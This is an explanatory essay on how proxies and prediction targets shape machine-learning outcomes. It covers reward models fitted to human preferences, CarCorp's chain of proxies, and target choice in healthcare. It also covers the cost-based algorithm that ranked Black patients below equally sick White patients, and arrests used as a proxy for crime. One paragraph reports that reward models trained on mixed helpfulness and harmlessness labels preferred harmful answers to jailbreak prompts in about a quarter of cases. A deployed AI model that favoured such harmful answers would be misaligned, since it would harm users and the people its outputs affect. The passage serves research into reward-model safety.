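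### Whether better data would be enough

Many people would blame the data in these cases rather than the algorithm, and Cunningham and Delany agree that the data is usually at fault. Prospect's *How to make better algorithms* says that face-analysis models give better results on darker faces when companies provide better data. The digit experiment also partly supports this view, since the private model did well on 2s, of which it had thousands of examples. Restoring the missing 8s would probably close much of the gap.

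Collecting more examples of a scarce group is likely to help if the group follows a pattern that the model can represent. In the two-slope example, more examples do not help until the team also changes the model. The privacy effect can also occur without scarcity. Demelius and colleagues cite work by Xu and colleagues in which even overrepresented groups could lose more accuracy if their data produced larger gradients.

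Hooker's own objection is that rebalancing a dataset requires knowing which groups are at risk and having labels that identify them, and a team often has neither. Changing the model's design can be easier. Without group labels, a team can still compare a compressed model with the original and inspect the cases where they disagree.

Blanzeisky and Cunningham corrected for an algorithm's fault by adding invented records to its data. They altered the recorded group or outcome of real applicants to create more successful applicants in the disadvantaged group. After tuning, this brought the underestimation score close to 1. Because the invented records offset a fault in the algorithm, their success does not show that the original records were wrong. Even a score of 1 would not remove any past discrimination reflected in those records.

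### One reward function for many raters

Developers of chatbots make a version of the one-relationship assumption when they train on human preferences. They show people pairs of responses and ask which is better. They then fit a reward model, which gives each response a score, and train the chatbot to produce responses with high scores. The usual way to fit the scores is the Bradley-Terry formula, in which u(a) is the score of response a:

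P(a preferred to b) = exp(u(a)) / (exp(u(a)) + exp(u(b)))

Two responses with equal scores each win half of their comparisons, and a response with a lead of 1 wins about 73%. The formula contains a single function u, as if all raters shared one set of values and differed only through random noise. If 80% of raters choose b over a, the formula gives the same result whether everyone slightly prefers b but sometimes wavers, or 80% of people always want b and the rest always want a.

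*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines "hidden context" as anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the model's inputs, such as who the rater is, what instructions they followed and what mood they were in. In the paper's example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on customer feedback. Most customers have high incomes and prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college, so the chatbot learns to mention it less.

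Suppose 80% of customers have high incomes and lose 1 unit of benefit when the chatbot mentions the grant, while the 20% with low incomes gain 10. Mentioning the grant produces an average gain of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units. But raters prefer the response without it in 80% of comparisons, so the formula scores the response that mentions it lower by ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39. The comparisons and scores would be the same if the low-income customers gained 1,000 units, because raters report which response they prefer but not by how much.

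With more than two responses, majority preference does not determine the ranking either. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, when developers choose the pairs to compare at random, the scores rank responses by Borda count, a voting rule that orders responses by their average win rate against the others. If 60% of raters rank three responses A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A, then A beats each rival in 60% of comparisons. B beats A in 40% and C in 100%, an average of 70%, so B gets the highest score although most raters prefer A to both alternatives. Without C, A would come first. Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences, for example by ranking a strong rival to their favorite last.

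The single-reward assumption is harmless when the differences between raters act like independent noise with the same distribution for every response, because the scores then rank responses by average benefit. But Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover that ranking from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Whether average benefit is the right goal is a value judgement. Giving less weight to strong preferences hurts the low-income students, but it also limits the influence of people with extreme and dangerous wishes.

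Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested reward models trained on a public dataset in which raters had judged half of the response pairs for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. The test used pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful answers out of a chatbot. A model trained only on the harmlessness judgements preferred the harmful answer in 3.7% of cases, and one trained only on the helpfulness judgements did so in 52.4%. A model trained on both sets, with no record of which criterion the raters had used for each pair, preferred the harmful answer in 25.1% of cases.

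The proposed remedy is a reward model that returns a range of possible scores for each response, so that wide ranges reveal disagreement. One version judged each response by a score near the bottom of its range. The harmful answer then scored higher in 13.4% of cases, and accuracy at picking the more helpful response to ordinary prompts was 66.2%, against 68.2% for the standard model. Without this adjustment, the same model scored the harmful answer higher in 32.1% of cases, more often than the standard model did. Detecting disagreement was therefore not enough to improve safety, and the improvement came from judging responses by the low end of their ranges.

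## How a goal becomes a prediction target, and why the choice goes unexamined

People must first decide what a learning algorithm should predict. Outsiders seldom see this work, because most of it happens before there is a model to examine. Passi and Barocas give an unusually detailed account of it. One of them worked as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce and media company from June to November 2017, interviewed staff more than 50 times and wrote more than 400 pages of field notes. The names in their account are pseudonyms.

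### A car-finance company looks for good leads

CarCorp, a subsidiary of the company, collects the details of people who want to buy a car on credit but have low credit scores (roughly 300 to 600) or little credit history. It sells these details, known as leads, to car dealers. CarCorp's project manager wanted to use data science to improve the leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

Staff had different ideas about what "quality" meant. Some thought it depended on the person's salary, and others on whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They all agreed that a good lead brings the dealer business, so they defined quality as "financeability", meaning whether the dealer could finance the purchase. Because each dealer had its own approval process, one might finance a person another would refuse. The team therefore set out to predict which dealer was most likely to approve each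 lead.

To do this it needed records of dealers' past decisions, but few dealers shared them because they gained little by doing so. The data scientists urged the business side to start collecting these records. Meanwhile, both groups looked for a substitute in the existing data.

They chose credit scores, which weigh heavily in dealers' decisions. Analysts had already found that adding scores improved their predictions of who could get finance. But US law prevented CarCorp from getting exact scores from credit bureaus without each person's explicit consent. Affiliates and outside lending agencies supplied approximate scores for only about 10% of its leads. The team hoped to use machine learning to predict the scores of the other 90%.

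The approximate scores came as ranges, and suppliers divided the scale in different places. One might use 476–525 and 526–575, and another 451–500 and 501–550. These ranges overlap, so the team could not use them directly as classes for a model to predict. While a data scientist called Alex was trying to reconcile them, the business analysts suggested that the model predict only whether a person's score was above or below 500, because market research and trade wisdom held that a score above 500 made approval much more likely. Ranges such as 376–425 and 401–450 could now go into the same class. But the range 476–525 included scores on both sides of 500, and it contained many people.

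Alex's models did little better than chance at separating the people in that range. Free tax statistics for each postal area didn't help. The team considered buying data from Experian, a credit bureau, but Alex couldn't tell whether the data would be useful until the team had them, and nobody wanted to pay for data that might be useless. Two months later the company halted the project.

Alex blamed the data. Ron, a business analyst, thought that his side had perhaps expected "magic" and that the problem was too hard. He argued that people have good credit for one reason but bad credit for thousands of reasons, many of which never reach a database. He believed that a model could tell a score of 750 from one of 450, but CarCorp's customers were all at the low end. Passi and Barocas observe that Ron was now explaining why it is hard to sort people with scores around 500, although the project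 had begun with the question of what makes a lead good. He said this in November, after the project had stopped, so hindsight may have influenced his explanation.

### Chains of proxies

Passi and Barocas call the result a chain of proxies, because each measure stood in for the one before it. The table shows each substitution in the chain, and the last column adds an assumption it depended on.

| What the team wanted to know | What it used instead | What had to be true |
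|---|---|---|
| Whether dealers will keep buying leads | Lead quality | Dealers leave because of poor leads, and not mainly over price |
| Lead quality | Financeability | People who can get a loan go on to buy a car |
| Financeability | Dealers' decisions | Dealers will go on approving the kind of people they approved before |
| Dealers' decisions | A credit score above 500 | The same dividing line works for every dealer |

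Each substitution is plausible, but the losses can add up. Take the last three rows, and suppose that every measure has a correlation of 0.8 with the one it replaces, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no linear relationship. If each measure is related to the earlier ones only through the measure it directly replaces, the correlations multiply:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51

Squaring this number shows that the final measure accounts for about 26% of the variation in lead quality. A team that checked each link separately would see three strong relationships, even though the final measure leaves about three quarters of that variation unexplained.

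Without that condition, the outcome could be better or much worse. Three links of 0.8 can produce an overall correlation as low as −0.35, meaning that higher scores would go with slightly worse leads. This is possible because the part of dealers' decisions that follows credit scores may not be the part that reflects lead quality. The only way to find the actual correlation is to measure it directly between the two ends of the chain.

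Even a high correlation between a proxy and the outcome of interest is not enough for every purpose. *proxymate* (2026), a paper on diagnosing and correcting estimates made from proxies, points out that such a proxy can still give systematically wrong estimates. A bathroom scale that adds five kilograms to everyone's weight correlates perfectly with true weight. It would rank people correctly, but a doctor who used it to calculate doses would get every dose wrong.

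CarCorp's last substitution also changed who could benefit. Under the plan to match leads with dealers, a person with a score of 480 would have had some chance of reaching a dealer willing to lend, but the 500 rule would have made that person a bad lead even if dealers had financed similar people before. Passi and Barocas do not conclude that matching was fairer. A model trained on dealers' past decisions would have repeated any prejudice in them, whereas a rule based on scores might have brought dealers customers they would normally have overlooked. The staff changed the target because of missing records, overlapping ranges and the cost of data, without explicitly debating these consequences.

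### Choosing among imperfect targets

CarCorp was a single company with an awkward dataset. *Measurement as Bricolage* (Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) looked for similar behaviour elsewhere through interviews with 15 data scientists, eight in education and seven in healthcare, between September and December 2023. Participants described how they had chosen targets in past projects. They then worked through a hypothetical case, such as predicting which students were "academically at risk", and saw how accurately a model could predict each candidate target.

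"Bricolage" is the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss's term for making things out of whatever is at hand. Guerdan and colleagues use it because their participants rarely defined a concept and then collected data to measure it. They started with the data they had and adjusted the target until it seemed good enough, judging it by five criteria:

| Criterion | The question it raises | Example from the interviews |
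|---|---|---|
| Validity | Does the target capture what we care about? | Time spent in an emergency department may depend on staffing and crowding as well as on illness |
| Predictive performance | Can a model predict it accurately? | A researcher replaced heart complications with kidney complications, which were easier to predict |
| Resource requirements | Can we afford to build and maintain it? | A maths platform used existing records to avoid giving pupils more tests |
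| Portability | Will it work in other places? | A veterinary team used coarse health information that was available across clinics |
| Simplicity | Can we explain it and keep it running? | An essay-scoring team rejected a model with several targets because its code was less reliable |

Participants were stricter about predictive performance than about validity. Several had a fixed minimum for performance. One required an AU-ROC of 0.7, meaning the model must give a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative case at least 70% of the time. They set no such minimum for validity, and tolerated weaknesses in it if the stakes seemed low or the alternative was too complicated. Guerdan and colleagues attribute this partly to the fact that software can reduce predictive performance to one number, while validity requires a judgement based on several kinds of evidence.

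The difference matters most when people replace a target that fails a criterion with another target. The researcher who switched from heart to kidney complications was studying diabetes and had found the heart outcome hard to predict. The kidney outcome was closely related to the blood and urine markers, or similar biological measurements, that the model already used as features. This made it unclear whether the model had found a real predictive signal or was largely recovering the outcome's definition. The researcher accepted this because the project was only meant to demonstrate a new method, but said the concern would matter more in a clinic.

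A simple calculation shows how a swap can mislead. If a prediction is related to need only through the target, then:

r(prediction, need) = r(prediction, target) × r(target, need)

Suppose a hospital could train its model to predict nurses' assessments, which have a correlation of 0.8 with patients' need. If the model's predictions have a correlation of only 0.5 with the assessments, their correlation with need would be 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. Days in hospital might be much easier to predict, at 0.9, but have a correlation of only 0.4 with need, which gives 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. The team would see 0.9 against 0.5 and choose days in hospital, the worse target. If days in hospital had a correlation of 0.6 with need, the result would be 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, and they would be the better target. The held-out test measures only how well the model predicts its target, so the team cannot use it to find out which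 case applies.

Repeatedly swapping targets can gradually lower a team's standards. Guerdan and colleagues call this "standard erosion" and found signs of it in several projects, where participants had relaxed their demands for validity to gain accuracy or simplicity. They suggest that teams set a minimum for each criterion before they start. A team could still change its target, but it would notice when the new one fell below the original minimums.

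Swapping was one of five strategies that participants used. They also borrowed targets from earlier projects ("piggybacking"), combined several outcomes ("composing"), adjusted a definition in small steps ("refining"), and used an easily obtained measure after checking it against a better but scarcer one ("bridging"). One participant borrowed the usual accuracy measure for automated essay scoring and found that the resulting model almost never gave the top mark, although some pupils submitted dozens of drafts trying to earn it. Another estimated students' "academic work ethic" from the gap between their school grades and the grades their test scores would predict. The estimate matched later graduation records fairly well, but it depended on the assumption that effort, rather than something like illness or a part-time job, explains the gap.

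### Why nobody goes back to check

A team can still test the assumptions behind a target after choosing it. The 22 practitioners whom Mothilal and colleagues interviewed gave several reasons why teams seldom do.

Many participants started looking for assumptions only after something had surprised them. A technical lead said that their team does some basic exploration of the data, takes certain things for granted and builds a model. If the results are much better than expected, the team checks whether something is wrong with the most influential features. Others became suspicious when the data fell too neatly into categories or when a result had unexpected consequences for the business. One participant called this an "innocent until proven guilty mindset". It can expose leakage, where a model has used information that wouldn't be available when making a real prediction, because leakage tends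 to produce implausibly good scores. But a false assumption that produces ordinary scores will not prompt a check. CarCorp's model attracted attention because it predicted badly. If it had sorted people around the 500 line with 85% accuracy, the staff would have had less reason to ask whether the line was a good guide to dealers' decisions.

People stop recognising other assumptions as assumptions. A developer told Mothilal and colleagues that the most basic one is that numbers can model human behaviour, and that without it there would be no work to do. If somebody with authority vouches for an assumption, it can become a requirement that colleagues build to without questioning. If the team lacks the time or money to investigate an assumption, they may record it as a limitation and keep relying on it. The 500 line began as a market research finding and ended up defining the task, which made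 it something like a requirement.

One assumption may also rest on another. A scientist in the study worried that users would see a meaningful difference between confidence scores of 0.95 and 0.97, and so replaced the numbers with "high", "medium" and "low". This removed that misunderstanding but introduced the assumption that everyone understands "high" in the same way. A designer who worked with state organisations described a questionnaire that flagged risks in AI systems and then asked teams to write a plan for reducing them. Some people objected that even a horrific system could pass if its developers wrote a plan. The procedure depended on the assumption that the plans would work.

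Finally, written records often leave out the reasons. Some organisations keep "assumption trackers", but one participant said these contain little more than a short description and the name of the person responsible. Another technical lead described rewriting an assumption several times to get it down to one clear sentence, then later forgetting the thinking behind it. A reader who finds "a good lead has a credit score above 500" in such a tracker would not learn that the team had wanted data on dealers' decisions but could not get it. Even full records may go unread. A lead data scientist admitted to treating the safety reports that accompany language models like "terms and conditions".

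These are recollections, but Ferreira, Steinmacher and colleagues (2026), in *Requirements Nobody Wrote Down*, found similar gaps in a project's own files. They followed 15 months of work on software that sorts by theme the proposals from Brazil's national public consultation platform. From 43 documents, programs and meeting notes, they reconstructed 95 requirements and criteria, of which the team had explicitly recorded only 38. The team had recorded none of the 17 criteria for what would make the project worthwhile.

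The Brazilian team had to choose categories to predict rather than a number, but availability again played a large part. The team adopted an official government vocabulary, which a former director of the body that requested the work called "the best parameterized one available at that moment". The same director criticised it as the language of the administration and not of citizens. Although almost every proposal touched on several policies, the team limited the output to two categories for simplicity. One participant had expected a high hit rate but admitted that nobody had defined what counted as high, and said that nobody had evaluated whether the feature was useful. Ferreira and colleagues found no sign that the managers and citizens it was meant for had ever confirmed that it was useful.

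### How far the interviews can be trusted

Small interview studies are useful for discovering that a practice exists, but much less so for measuring how common it is. If 10% of practitioners swap targets that their models predict poorly, a random sample of 22 has about a 90% chance of including at least one who does (1 − 0.9²² ≈ 0.90). But if 11 of the 22 did it, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 72%.

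Neither sample was random. Guerdan and colleagues recruited through their own professional networks and wanted people who knew education or healthcare well. Mothilal and colleagues selected their 22 participants from 52 volunteers, favouring those with substantial experience or close involvement in responsible AI work. People who agree to spend an hour discussing assumptions may think about them more than their colleagues do, so ordinary practice could be less careful than these studies suggest.

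Interviews are also a poor way to find assumptions that people don't know they hold. Mothilal and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by having participants analyse passages from three language models' documentation, but criticising somebody else's document is easier than noticing a gap in one's own reasoning. Passi and Barocas watched events as they happened. They chose the CarCorp project because problem formulation was especially visible in it, though they report similar dynamics in several other projects at the company. Ferreira and colleagues had records with dates, but their first author belonged to the team under study, and they interviewed no citizens.

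The four studies used different methods in different settings and found similar behaviour, so the pattern is unlikely to be specific to one company. They did not measure how often a convenient target leads to worse decisions. That requires comparing targets with the outcomes people care about, which interviews cannot do.

### Whether the compromises are reasonable

Guerdan and colleagues defend working with the data available. A data scientist cannot train a model on records that don't exist, and collecting new ones burdens other people. The team at the maths platform in their study wanted to know whether rewriting its lessons had helped weak readers, but it had reading-test scores from only a small fraction of schools, and further tests would have taken time from lessons. The team built a model that estimated reading ability from how pupils worked through an early lesson, then checked the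 estimates against the scores it had. Guerdan and colleagues argue that requiring teams to fix their target before training a model would prevent this kind of improvisation. Passi and Barocas likewise say that every translation of a goal into a prediction problem is imperfect, and that they did not mean to blame CarCorp's staff for failing to find a perfect one.

This is a good reason to use an imperfect target but a weaker reason to leave it unchecked, because checking a target usually takes far less data than training a model. CarCorp had too few approval records to predict each dealer's decisions, but it might have had enough to test the 500 rule. With a random sample of 200 decisions about people who scored below 500, it could have estimated the share who got finance to within about seven percentage points. The dealers who shared their records may not have been typical, so the estimate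 would have been rough, but it would still have been better evidence than trade wisdom about whether the rule excluded many people whom dealers would accept.

The choice of target is also too important to treat as a technical detail. *Multi-Target Multiplicity* (Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues, 2023) examines programmes with a fixed number of places and several defensible targets. One of its measures is the share of selected people who would lose their place under some other model that predicts the same target almost as well. If this were true of 30 of the 200 patients chosen for a hospital's care programme, the share would be 15%. The paper then allows the target to vary too. On a healthcare dataset, the choice of target could change who was selected considerably more than the choice among nearly equal models of one target. Teams that spend much longer comparing models than choosing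 a target may therefore be misdirecting their effort. When several targets are defensible, teams can also look for one that reduces gaps between groups.

Scarcity doesn't explain every poor choice either. CarCorp's parent was a multi-billion-dollar company. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Avoid ML Failures by Asking the Right Questions* describes projects that failed because talented, well-resourced teams had misunderstood something simple about the business. TechSpot reports that the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, interviewed 65 experienced data scientists and engineers about failed AI projects and found that the most common cause of failure was that people in the business had misunderstood or miscommunicated the problem to be solved. Engineers have a reason to blame their clients, but the finding suggests that more data would not have saved many of these projects.

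Access to people who know the work can matter as much as access to data. Stanford HAI's *Why Corporate AI Projects Succeed or Fail* (2025) describes research by Arvind Karunakaran and two colleagues, who spent four years observing developers at a fashion company. The same team succeeded with a tool for distributing products to shops and later failed with one for improving "retail productivity", the ratio of a shop's sales to its payroll costs. For the first tool, the developers could consult about ten specialists who did much the same job and cared about the result. For the second, they faced nearly 200 store managers with different shops and customers, many of whom considered the ratio peripheral to running a shop well. The researchers chose these two projects because they contrasted so clearly, and other cases may be more mixed. Still, the managers' indifference was a warning about the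 target, and it would have been easy to ask them the reason for it.

A participant in Guerdan and colleagues' study had a model that accurately predicted the results of tests for coeliac disease. The clinic wanted to screen everyone, but the participant realised that doctors had tested only patients who already seemed ill. The participant could find no way round this and reasonably ended the project, only later learning of case-control methods, a family of statistical techniques from another field that seemed well suited to the problem.

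A compromise that is reasonable in one project can also be unreasonable in the next. The kidney target was defensible as a way to demonstrate a method. But data scientists often borrow targets from earlier work. If the published record doesn't explain why this one was acceptable, a hospital team could adopt it for real patients without knowing that its creator had doubts about using it in a clinic.

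## When the recorded outcome stands in for what matters

Researchers need records of both a proxy and the thing it replaces to find out how using the proxy affects people, and they seldom have both. They had both for an American algorithm that used the cost of a patient's care as a proxy for need, and they had partial records for the use of arrests as a proxy for crime. The same problem now affects language models, because developers use test scores as proxies for abilities such as reasoning.

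### Measurement models

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, borrow from the social sciences a way of writing down what a proxy assumes. A measurement model is a set of equations linking a construct to things that people can record. For socioeconomic status, the simplest one uses income. If s is a person's status, i their true income and î the income on record, the model is:

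s = i  and  î = i

Setting s = i means assuming that status consists only of income, so an artist with large savings and low earnings counts as poor. Income records must also be free of errors for î = i to hold.

A recorded income can misrepresent what someone earns even when every entry is accurate. Universal Credit, a British welfare benefit, calculated a claimant's monthly income by adding up the wages they received in a one-month period set by the date of their claim. If someone was paid £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April, both payments could fall in the same period. The system then treated them as earning £2,000 a month and cut their benefit. As with Robodebt, the arithmetic was correct, but the system made a false assumption about when people get paid.

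Errors can also differ between groups. Men and women both overstate their height on dating websites, but men do so more often and by larger amounts. Comparing the sexes using these profiles would exaggerate the difference in height.

### Reliability and construct validity

Jacobs and Wallach recommend two kinds of check. The first is for reliability, which means that a measurement comes out the same when repeated under the same conditions. Many American school districts have rated teachers with "value-added" models, which infer a teacher's effectiveness from changes in pupils' test scores. Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience, scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. His teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much.

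Construct validity concerns whether a measurement means what its users think it means. Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven aspects. The table phrases each aspect as a question, and its last column gives a finding that would count against using days in hospital to measure need, as our imaginary hospital does.

| Aspect | Question | Evidence against days in hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the results look plausible? | Patients with minor injuries rank above patients with failing kidneys |
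| Content validity | Does the measure cover the whole construct and nothing else? | It ignores constant pain at home |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with trusted measures of the same thing? | Nurses' assessments produce a very different ranking |
| Discriminant validity | Does it avoid tracking something else? | The ranking closely follows how near patients live to the hospital |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related facts that nobody used to build it? | High-ranked patients have normal blood tests |
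| Hypothesis validity | Does it support what experts already know about the construct? | Need appears to fall as patients get older |
| Consequential validity | What happens when people use it? | Doctors keep patients in longer to win them a place |

Predictive validity differs from the held-out test because it uses outcomes that played no part in the measure. Convergent validity can mislead if the trusted measure has the same flaw as the measure being tested. For example, two tools that both predict arrests will probably agree, but that doesn't show that either one measures crime.

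A proxy can also include too much. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, describes a British government system for detecting welfare fraud. Fraud requires intent, which is hard to establish, so the department used inaccuracy in a claim as its proxy. This grouped honest mistakes with fraud. Later investigations found that the system made more errors for some groups, with differences by age and disability. A proxy that sounds like common sense can have a similar flaw. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, imagines a company that defines a good employee as one who is rarely late. If immigrants tend to live further from work, traffic and unreliable trains will lower their scores even if they do the job better than their colleagues.

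### An algorithm that predicted cost

American health systems run programmes much like our hospital's, which give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Many use commercial software to choose the patients. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined one widely used product. By industry estimates, such tools scored about 200 million people in the United States each year.

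The software used a year of a patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs, but not race. It predicted the patient's total medical costs in the following year, and health systems treated the prediction as a measure of need. At the hospital that supplied the data, patients who scored above the 97th percentile were automatically considered for the programme. The hospital asked doctors to consider enrolling patients who scored above the 55th.

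Obermeyer and colleagues had scores, insurance claims and medical records from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients, all of them insured. They compared patients who had the same score. A score R is calibrated across the two groups for an outcome Y if, at every score, the average outcome is the same in both:

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White]

When Y was cost, this was roughly true. When Y was illness, it was not.

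| Patients with similar scores | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Cost in the following year, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Cost in the following year, in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic conditions than White patients with the same score. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had more severe diabetes, kidney disease and anaemia, as well as higher blood pressure and cholesterol.

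Black patients were much sicker than White patients, with an average of 1.9 active chronic conditions against 1.2, but their average score was only slightly higher, too small a difference to reflect this. A team that checked only average costs and scores would have missed the problem, and might have concluded that the software favoured Black patients, because both averages were higher for them. Their care cost an average of $8,442 a year, against $7,540 for White patients.

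To estimate how many places were at stake, the researchers simulated replacing White patients just above the threshold with Black patients just below it who had more chronic conditions. They continued until the patients at the margin were equally ill, which raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used each patient's race and later illnesses, which a real model would not, so 46.5% indicates the size of the disparity and not what a hospital could achieve by changing its software.

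### How equal need becomes unequal cost

Costs record the care that people receive, which depends on both their need and their access to care. In a simple model, let N be the cost of all the care a patient needs and a the share of it that they get. Their recorded cost is then:

C = a × N

Suppose two patients each need $10,000 of care a year. One gets 90% of it and costs $9,000. The other gets 72% and costs $7,200. A model that predicts both costs perfectly gives the patient with better access a higher score, although their needs are equal. To reach the same score, the patient with worse access would have to need $12,500 of care, or 25% more.

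Leaving out race doesn't close this gap, because past claims already reflect how much care a person received. Obermeyer and colleagues write that "accurate prediction of costs necessarily means being racially biased on health".

The records fit this account. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 less than care for White patients with the same specific conditions. Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis, which suggests that many received care late.

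The data do not show why. Lack of insurance cannot be the reason, because everyone in the study was insured. Obermeyer and colleagues point to research on other barriers, such as transport, childcare and inflexible jobs, and on discrimination and mistrust. In one trial that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or White doctors, those who saw a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care. Some of the difference could also come from White patients receiving care they did not need. If so, the remedy for the health system would be different, but cost would still be a poor measure of need.

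### Training on other targets

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three models of their own on the same features, again without race, and changed only the target. The first predicted total costs, the second avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. They tested the models on a held-out third of the data. The table shows how much of each outcome came from the 3% of patients with the highest scores.

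| Target | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on its own target, but none was far behind on the others. A team could have used these figures to justify choosing any of the three. But changing the target from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group.

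Doctors helped decide who joined the programme, so they could have corrected the software's scores, but they appear to have changed little. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made the figure 18.3%, a difference that chance could easily explain. Choosing those with the worst predicted health among patients with similar scores would have made it 26.9%.

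These records are now more than a decade old, but the software was still in use across the country when the study appeared in October 2019. The researchers then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Together they tried a new target that combined health with cost, without changing the features or training process. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. The researchers described this as an experiment and said that they and the manufacturer hoped to include the improvement in a future version, so it is good evidence that the problem could be fixed, but not that hospitals received the fix. Other products probably had the same flaw. In 2016 the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms of this type, judging their accuracy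 by how well they predicted cost.

### Whether cost can be the right target

An insurer setting next year's budget needs to predict its members' costs, including the effects of unequal access to care, and the software was well calibrated for that. Obermeyer and colleagues also call the manufacturer's choice to predict cost reasonable for the care programme, because the programme aimed partly to save money and the patients with the highest future costs might offer the largest savings.

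Even if a hospital cares only about saving money, total cost may be the wrong target. Care programmes save money mostly by preventing crises that send patients to an emergency department or a hospital bed. They increase some costs, such as visits to family doctors and help at home. A patient on an expensive but stable treatment has high costs that calls from a nurse cannot reduce. Avoidable costs fit the financial aim better, and in the experiment the model that predicted them also put more Black patients in the top group.

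Every alternative to cost as a measure of health need is also a proxy. A count of chronic conditions treats mild asthma and heart failure as equal, and it includes only illnesses that a doctor has diagnosed, so, like cost, it depends on access to care. If doctors miss more illness in Black patients, the count understates their need, and the true gap is larger than the study found.

However, researchers can check proxies with different weaknesses against one another. A laboratory result doesn't depend on what a hospital charges or on whether a doctor has entered a diagnosis, although the patient still has to get the test. Diagnoses, blood tests and blood pressure readings all suggested that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score, and it is very unlikely that all of them were wrong in the same direction.

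If several targets remain defensible after such checks, a team can combine them. Watson-Daniels and colleagues did this with a public version of the hospital data, which was partly artificial to protect patients' privacy. They trained one model for each of the three targets, put the predictions on a common scale and took a weighted average:

score = α₁ × total cost + α₂ × avoidable cost + α₃ × chronic conditions

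The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1. A weight of 1 on total cost gives the original kind of model. The researchers found that the weights that selected the most Black patients were 0.05 for total cost, 0 for avoidable cost and 0.95 for chronic conditions. The resulting score still captured a reasonable share of the costs and illnesses, and the hospital could keep the separate cost model for its budget.

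They also found that nearly 5% of patients would be selected under some weights but not others. Switching between almost equally accurate models of a single target could remove only 1% to 2% of the selected patients. These figures are not directly comparable, because the first is a share of all patients and the second is a share of those selected.

When the top 10% of patients received places, more than half of those selected kept theirs under any weights. The hospital can tell these patients that no reasonable choice of target would have changed its decision. For patients who would get a place under some weights but not others, the choice of weights decides the outcome, and that choice is partly a value judgement about which kinds of need should count most.

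### Arrest as a proxy for offending

Courts face a similar problem when they use software to predict whether a defendant will commit another crime. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji et al., 2025) cites a 2019 figure that more than 60% of Americans live in places that use such tools. Nobody has a complete record of crimes, so developers use arrests. COMPAS, one of the best-known tools, defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. This definition leaves out crimes that lead to no arrest and includes arrests of innocent people.

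Many researchers accept that arrests are a poor guide to drug and traffic offences, because police find more of these wherever they look harder. They have had more confidence in arrests for violent crime, where officers have less discretion. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) tested this confidence by calculating how often police made an arrest in about 3.5 million police-recorded violent incidents in 16 states between 2007 and 2016. Each incident involved one victim and one offender, both recorded as Black or White.

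| Offence | White offenders arrested | Black offenders arrested |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |

Overall, police arrested 56% of White offenders and 42% of Black offenders, which may surprise people who expect arrest data to overstate Black offending. Most of the gap came from where the crimes took place. In Memphis, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest, and 89% of the offenders were Black. In the Nashville area, 54% led to an arrest, and 57% of the offenders were Black. Within each area, police arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates. If the two areas had equal numbers of assaults and no racial gap within either, the combined arrest rate would be about 37% for Black offenders and 48% for White offenders, because a larger share of Black offenders than of White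 offenders were in Memphis.

This matters for any model trained on arrests. If Memphis and Nashville each released 1,000 people from jail, and 400 in each city went on to commit one assault, these arrest rates would produce 104 new arrests in Memphis and 216 in Nashville. A model could learn that the people in Nashville are about twice as dangerous, even though both groups behaved the same way. Arrest rates also vary by crime. Police make an arrest in relatively few rape cases, so a model trained on arrests may underestimate the risk posed by sex offenders. A defendant's past arrests, which these tools often use as features, contain the same errors.

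Fogliato and colleagues discuss two possible reasons why arrest rates are lower in places with more Black offenders. Police may put less effort into crimes with Black victims, or residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them. The researchers could not tell from the data which explanation is right. When they used a statistical model to separate the effect of race from the circumstances of the crime, the estimated effect changed in size, and sometimes in direction, depending on which incidents they included. They concluded that the results should not be interpreted as a causal effect of race.

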